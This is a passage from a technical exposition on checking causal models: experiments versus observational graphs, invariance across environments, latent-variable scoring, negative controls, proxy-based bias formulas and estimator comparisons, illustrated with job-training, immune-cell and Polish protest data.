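The complete graph predicts that smoking raises the rate of heart disease by 46 percentage points, and the front-door graph predicts 6. Suppose an experiment assigned n people to smoke and n not to. To reject the front-door graph with 80% probability when the complete graph is right, it would need

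n = (1.96 · √0.493 + 0.84 · √0.389)² / (0.46 − 0.06)² ≈ 23

where 0.493 and 0.389 are the summed outcome variances of the two groups under the front-door graph and the complete graph. So 46 people could answer a question that unlimited observational records leave open.

Researchers cannot ethically make people smoke, but they can offer randomly chosen smokers help with quitting. If the help makes an extra 10% of them quit, and quitting fully reverses the effect of smoking, the predicted reductions are only 4.6 and 0.6 points. The trial then needs about 4,300 smokers.

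A wrong prediction counts against the model, unless the experiment changed something besides smoking or the participants differed from the people in the records. A correct prediction supports the model only for the intervention tested, and only as precisely as the experiment measured its effect. With 46 people, the experiment could not distinguish the 6-point effect estimated from the front-door graph from zero. Doing so would take about 2,150 people.

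An experiment on smoking also leaves the rest of the graph untested. Suppose a third graph has smoking causing both hypertension and heart disease, a latent variable confounding hypertension and heart disease, and no effect of hypertension on heart disease. This graph fits the records perfectly and also predicts 46 points. But it implies that lowering blood pressure would not prevent heart disease, whereas hypertension adds 10 points under the complete graph. Only an experiment on blood pressure could distinguish the two graphs.

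The best-known check of this kind on real data uses the National Supported Work Demonstration, a US job-training programme that assigned places at random. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from general surveys and checked whether standard methods still recovered the experimental result. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reproduces his benchmarks, in which training raised yearly earnings by $886 for men (standard error $476) and $851 for women (standard error $317).

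*Covariate Balancing and the Equivalence of Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators* (2023) describes a variant that compares the experiment's control group with the survey group. Nobody in either group received the training, so a sound method should estimate an effect of zero.

*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) uses the programme to choose among causal graphs that differ on what led people into training. Its benchmark, from a sample with 185 trainees, is $1,794, with a standard error of $633. A rough 95% interval runs from $550 to $3,030, so graphs that imply very different effects could all pass the check.

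The paper also shows how the right graph can fail a comparison with an experiment. Suppose a population is split evenly into two groups. The first has a 20% chance of training and an effect of 0, and the second has an 80% chance and an effect of 1. A regression that correctly adjusts for group gives 0.5, but the average effect among trainees is 0.8. A mismatch with the experiment may therefore mean only that the two numbers average over different people.

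### Mechanisms that stay the same across environments

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a year or a laboratory condition, in which some part of the system works differently. If an environment changes how much people exercise but not how exercise affects the body, fitness should depend on its true causes in the same way as in other environments. Researchers can test this by comparing the distribution of fitness given its supposed causes across environments.

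A latent confounder breaks this invariance. In the exercise example, the programme that doubled the variance of exercise lowered the slope of fitness on exercise from 0.8 to 0.65, because motivation then accounted for a smaller share of that variance. Detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 480 records from each environment, compared with 7,900 for the constraint test in a single environment. The drop in slope is half the bias, so in this example the check becomes more powerful as the bias grows.

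Comparing the two environments also gives the true effect. The covariance of exercise and fitness rises from 0.8 to 1.3 while the variance of exercise rises from 1 to 2, so the effect is (1.3 − 0.8) / (2 − 1) = 0.5.

All this assumes that the programme does not affect motivation. If motivation also became twice as variable, its contribution to the covariance would double from 0.3 to 0.6, and the slope would be 0.8 in both environments. The chain without motivation would then pass a test of the slopes, and the calculation that gave 0.5 would give 0.8. A pass is also uninformative if the environments hardly differ. A failure shows that something is missing from the model, which may be a latent confounder, an omitted cause, or a direct effect of the environment on fitness.

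Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, assume that mechanisms vary independently of one another between environments, and derive conditional independences across datasets that fail only when there is hidden confounding. Their procedure was usually right on simulated and partly real data, particularly when the confounding bias was large.

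### Scoring graphs when nobody knows what changed

Often researchers know that the environments differ but not which variables changed. Taeb, Gamella and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and scoring Gaussian latent variable causal models with unknown additive interventions*, score causal graphs in this situation. For environment e, their model is

X = B · X + Γ · H + ε + δ

X contains the observed variables, H the latent ones and ε the ordinary noise, and δ is extra noise from the interventions. The effects B and Γ are the same in every environment. The variances of δ and H may change, so interventions can also act on the latent variables. The covariance matrix of the observed variables is then

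Σₑ = (I − B)⁻¹ · (Ωₑ + Γ · Ψₑ · Γᵀ) · (I − B)⁻ᵀ

where Ωₑ holds the variances of ε + δ and Ψₑ is the covariance matrix of H. For each candidate graph, the method finds the parameters that best fit all environments at once. It then penalizes the graph for its arrows and for the number of observed variables that had to change.

This score works only with limits on the latent part of the model. *Perturbations and Causality in Gaussian Latent Variable Models* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, proves that without them every graph reaches the same best fit, because enough latent variables can produce all the covariances by themselves. The penalty then selects the graph without any arrows. Taeb and colleagues avoid this by assuming either that a few latent variables each affect many observed ones, or that the researcher roughly knows how much the latent variables changed. If the interventions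 are also varied enough and some further conditions hold, the best-scoring graphs are those with the same conditional independences as the true graph and the same parents for every variable intervened on.

They applied the method to measurements of 11 molecules in human immune cells under eight conditions, seven of which involved a chemical intervention. They scored graphs that other researchers had published for these data. The three best all came from methods that allow for latent variables, and the best one used 1.16 latent variables on average over 50 random splits of the data. Among the candidates, this favours graphs with latent confounding over fully observed ones. But the test records came from the same eight conditions as the training records, so the ranking does not measure how well the best graph would predict data from a new condition.

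The method can also locate interventions. In data on California's ten largest reservoirs, divided into four periods by drought severity, it found the largest change at Lake Almanor. That reservoir released little or no water in the drought of 2014–2015, which supports the estimated location of the intervention but not the two latent variables in the fitted model.

### Testing invariance despite a latent confounder

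In *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) keep the latent variables fixed instead. They first show that a hidden mediator is harmless if nothing else confounds the relationship, because Y still depends on the mediator's observed causes in the same way in every environment.

For a latent confounder, they define a weaker form of invariance. The function that links Y to its observed causes and the distribution of its error stay the same, but the error may be correlated with the causes. Testing this in their linear Gaussian model requires that:

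- the environments change neither Y nor the latent variables;
- the effects of the latent variables add to those of the observed causes;
- every confounded cause has an instrument.

The test compares the errors across environments. In the exercise example, ordinary regression within each environment leaves an error variance of 0.91 in the first and 0.955 in the second. Using encouragement as an instrument gives the correct effect of 0.5, and the error variance is then 1 in both.

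In 50 simulated datasets of 1,000 samples each, the procedure found exactly the right set of causes 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the version that ignores confounding.

Borriero and colleagues also used two of the conditions from the immune-cell data. They looked for causes of two proteins, P38 and Erk, and first found Jnk, PKC and Akt (p = 0.60 for the hypothesis of invariance). When they hid Jnk, PKC and Akt failed the ordinary test, but the pair passed when they used four other molecules as instruments for PKC (p = 0.55). However, the researchers knew which variable was missing and chose the instruments from an established map of the network. The result shows that the method can work with such knowledge, but not that it would have discovered the confounder without it.

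### Variables that should show no effect

A negative control is a variable for which the true causal effect is known to be zero. Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions*, distinguish negative control outcomes, which the treatment cannot affect, from negative control exposures, which cannot affect the outcome of interest. If an analysis finds an effect anyway, confounding is the likely explanation, provided that the true effect really is zero.

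An apparent effect of zero is reassuring only if the negative control shares the confounders of the treatment and the outcome. For example, if wealth confounds the effect of a drug on recovery, a control unrelated to wealth will show no effect however strong that confounding is.

In the job-training data, earnings in 1975 can serve as a negative control outcome for earnings in 1978, because training cannot change earlier earnings. *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes* (2023) uses the apparent effect on 1975 earnings to correct the estimate for 1978. The correction depends on how similar the confounding is in the two years. People often enter training after losing income, so the confounding is probably weaker in 1978. If it is between half as strong as in 1975 and equally strong, the estimated effect is between −$1,249 and +$3,428. This range contains the experimental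 estimate of $1,794, but also zero.

### Proxies, and the bias when they fail

With one control of each kind, researchers can estimate the effect itself by treating the controls as proxies for the unmeasured confounders. This requires the two zero effects, and both proxies must also be related to the confounders and vary enough to capture them. If all the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the confounder. Cobzaru and colleagues point out that the data cannot test whether the proxies are related to the confounders or vary enough.

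One example is a study of right heart catheterization, a procedure used in intensive care, and 30-day survival. The original analysis adjusted for 71 variables, and a later one used early physiological measurements as proxies for the patients' underlying health. Suppose doctors trained to favour the procedure also favour other treatments that affect survival. The doctors' training would then be a second confounder, and the patients' measurements contain no information about it.

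For linear models, Cobzaru and colleagues derive the resulting bias. With one proxy of each kind and independent confounders of variance one, it simplifies to

bias = [c·γ − (c·μ) · (h·γ) / (h·μ)] / var(X)

h = θ − c · (c·θ) / var(X)

The lists c, γ, θ and μ each have one entry per confounder, and c·γ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The entries of c are the confounders' covariances with the treatment X. The other three lists hold the confounders' effects, with γ for the outcome, θ for the treatment-side proxy (the negative control exposure) and μ for the outcome-side proxy. The first term, c·γ / var(X), is the bias without adjustment, and the second is the correction from the proxies. The original formula is for a binary treatment, but the algebra is the same for a continuous one.

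The table applies this to the earlier example, in which U affects X, Y and two proxies, W₁ and W₂, and the true effect of X on Y is 1. The last row instead follows directly from the covariances. If both proxies depend only on U, their roles can be swapped.

| What is wrong | Estimate with W₁ on the treatment side | Estimate with W₂ on the treatment side | Estimate without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
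| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A second confounder, unrelated to the proxies, raises X and Y | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| A second confounder, unrelated to the proxies, raises X and lowers Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Another latent variable raises both proxies | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Another latent variable raises W₁ and lowers W₂ | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| W₂ has a direct effect of 0.2 on Y | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The second confounder has effects of size one, as does the latent variable that raises both proxies. The latent variable that pushes the proxies apart has effects of 0.8 and −0.5. In the third row, the biases from the two confounders happen to cancel. Adjusting for the proxies removes only one of these biases, so it introduces a bias into the estimate.

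The fifth row shows a more dangerous failure: when h·μ is close to zero, the correction becomes enormous and the bias has no limit. Cobzaru and colleagues prove that an extra common cause of the proxies cannot make the adjusted estimate worse than the unadjusted one if the confounder does not change the size of the treatment effect and both latent variables push the proxies' association in the same direction. In their 2022 preprint, they therefore tentatively recommend choosing positively associated proxies.

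Adjusting for a proxy as if it were the confounder is simpler but leaves some bias. Kottler and Cochran (2025), in *A simplified and robust proxy-based approach for overcoming unmeasured confounding*, show that in a linear model without interactions, this bias equals the effect of the confounder U on the outcome times the remaining difference in U between treated and untreated patients with the same proxy values. They note that such adjustment can be worse than none. In their earlier studies of hospital admission, modelling the confounder through proxies changed the conclusion from harmful to beneficial, which agreed better with clinical expectations. This agreement is weak confirmation, because researchers tend to question results less when they expected them.

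### Comparing estimators that need different assumptions

Swapping the roles of the proxies is an example of a general check. Two estimators that would agree if the assumed structure were right cannot both be trusted if they disagree by more than chance allows. The swap exposes the direct effect of W₂ on Y, since 1 differs from 0.8. In the four rows above it, the estimators agree on a wrong answer. They agree whenever

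cov(W₁, X) · cov(W₂, Y) = cov(W₁, Y) · cov(W₂, X)

which is a tetrad equation, and those four errors do not violate it.

The plain chain's estimate of the effect of exercise can be compared with the instrumental estimate in the same way. They differ by 0.3, which is the chain's constraint violation of 0.03 divided by the instrument's coefficient of 0.1. The comparison is therefore the constraint test in different units, so it requires about as many records and also cannot distinguish a missing confounder from a direct effect of encouragement. If the gap came from a direct effect alone, the chain's estimate would be almost exactly right.

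Huang and McCartan (2025), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, compare three estimators on data from communist Poland (sample size 206). They ask whether more secret agents in a municipality reduced individual protest, measured by refusals to work on Saturdays. The instrument is the number of local priests who secretly cooperated with the security service. The proxy analysis uses this number as the treatment-side proxy and former Russian occupation as the outcome-side proxy. Effects are in standard deviations.

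| Method | Estimated effect | Standard error | Smallest violation that could explain the whole estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on measured variables | −0.296 | 0.051 | 33% |
| Instrument | −0.805 | 0.108 | 1.7% |
| Proxies | −0.627 | 0.068 | 1.1% |

The regression and instrumental-variable estimates differ by 0.509. The standard error of this difference cannot exceed the sum of the two standard errors, 0.159, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model is linear with a constant effect, at least one of the two methods must be biased.

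The instrumental and proxy estimates are closer, but both assume that the cooperating priests had no direct effect on protest, and their agreement would be little evidence for that assumption. If those priests also persuaded parishioners not to protest, both estimates would be wrong.

The last column reports a sensitivity analysis, which helps to judge which estimate is more fragile. It gives a threshold for violations of each method's assumptions, measured as a share of variance explained. Huang and McCartan compared these thresholds with the violations that would result from omitting a confounder as strong as one of the measured variables, such as wealth or population. For regression, the largest such violation was 4.5%, well below the threshold of 33%. For the other two methods, it was about 10%, several times their thresholds.

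Their bias formula explains why the instrumental estimate is so fragile:

bias = [direct effect of the instrument + bias from its confounding with the outcome] / effect of the instrument on the treatment

In the exercise example, a direct effect of encouragement of only 0.03 would bias the instrumental estimate by 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3, as much as leaving out motivation biases the chain. In the Polish comparison, anyone who accepts the instrumental estimate must also believe that latent confounding makes the regression underestimate the effect by almost two thirds. The comparison does not prove that regression is closest to the truth, since nobody knows the size of the actual violations.
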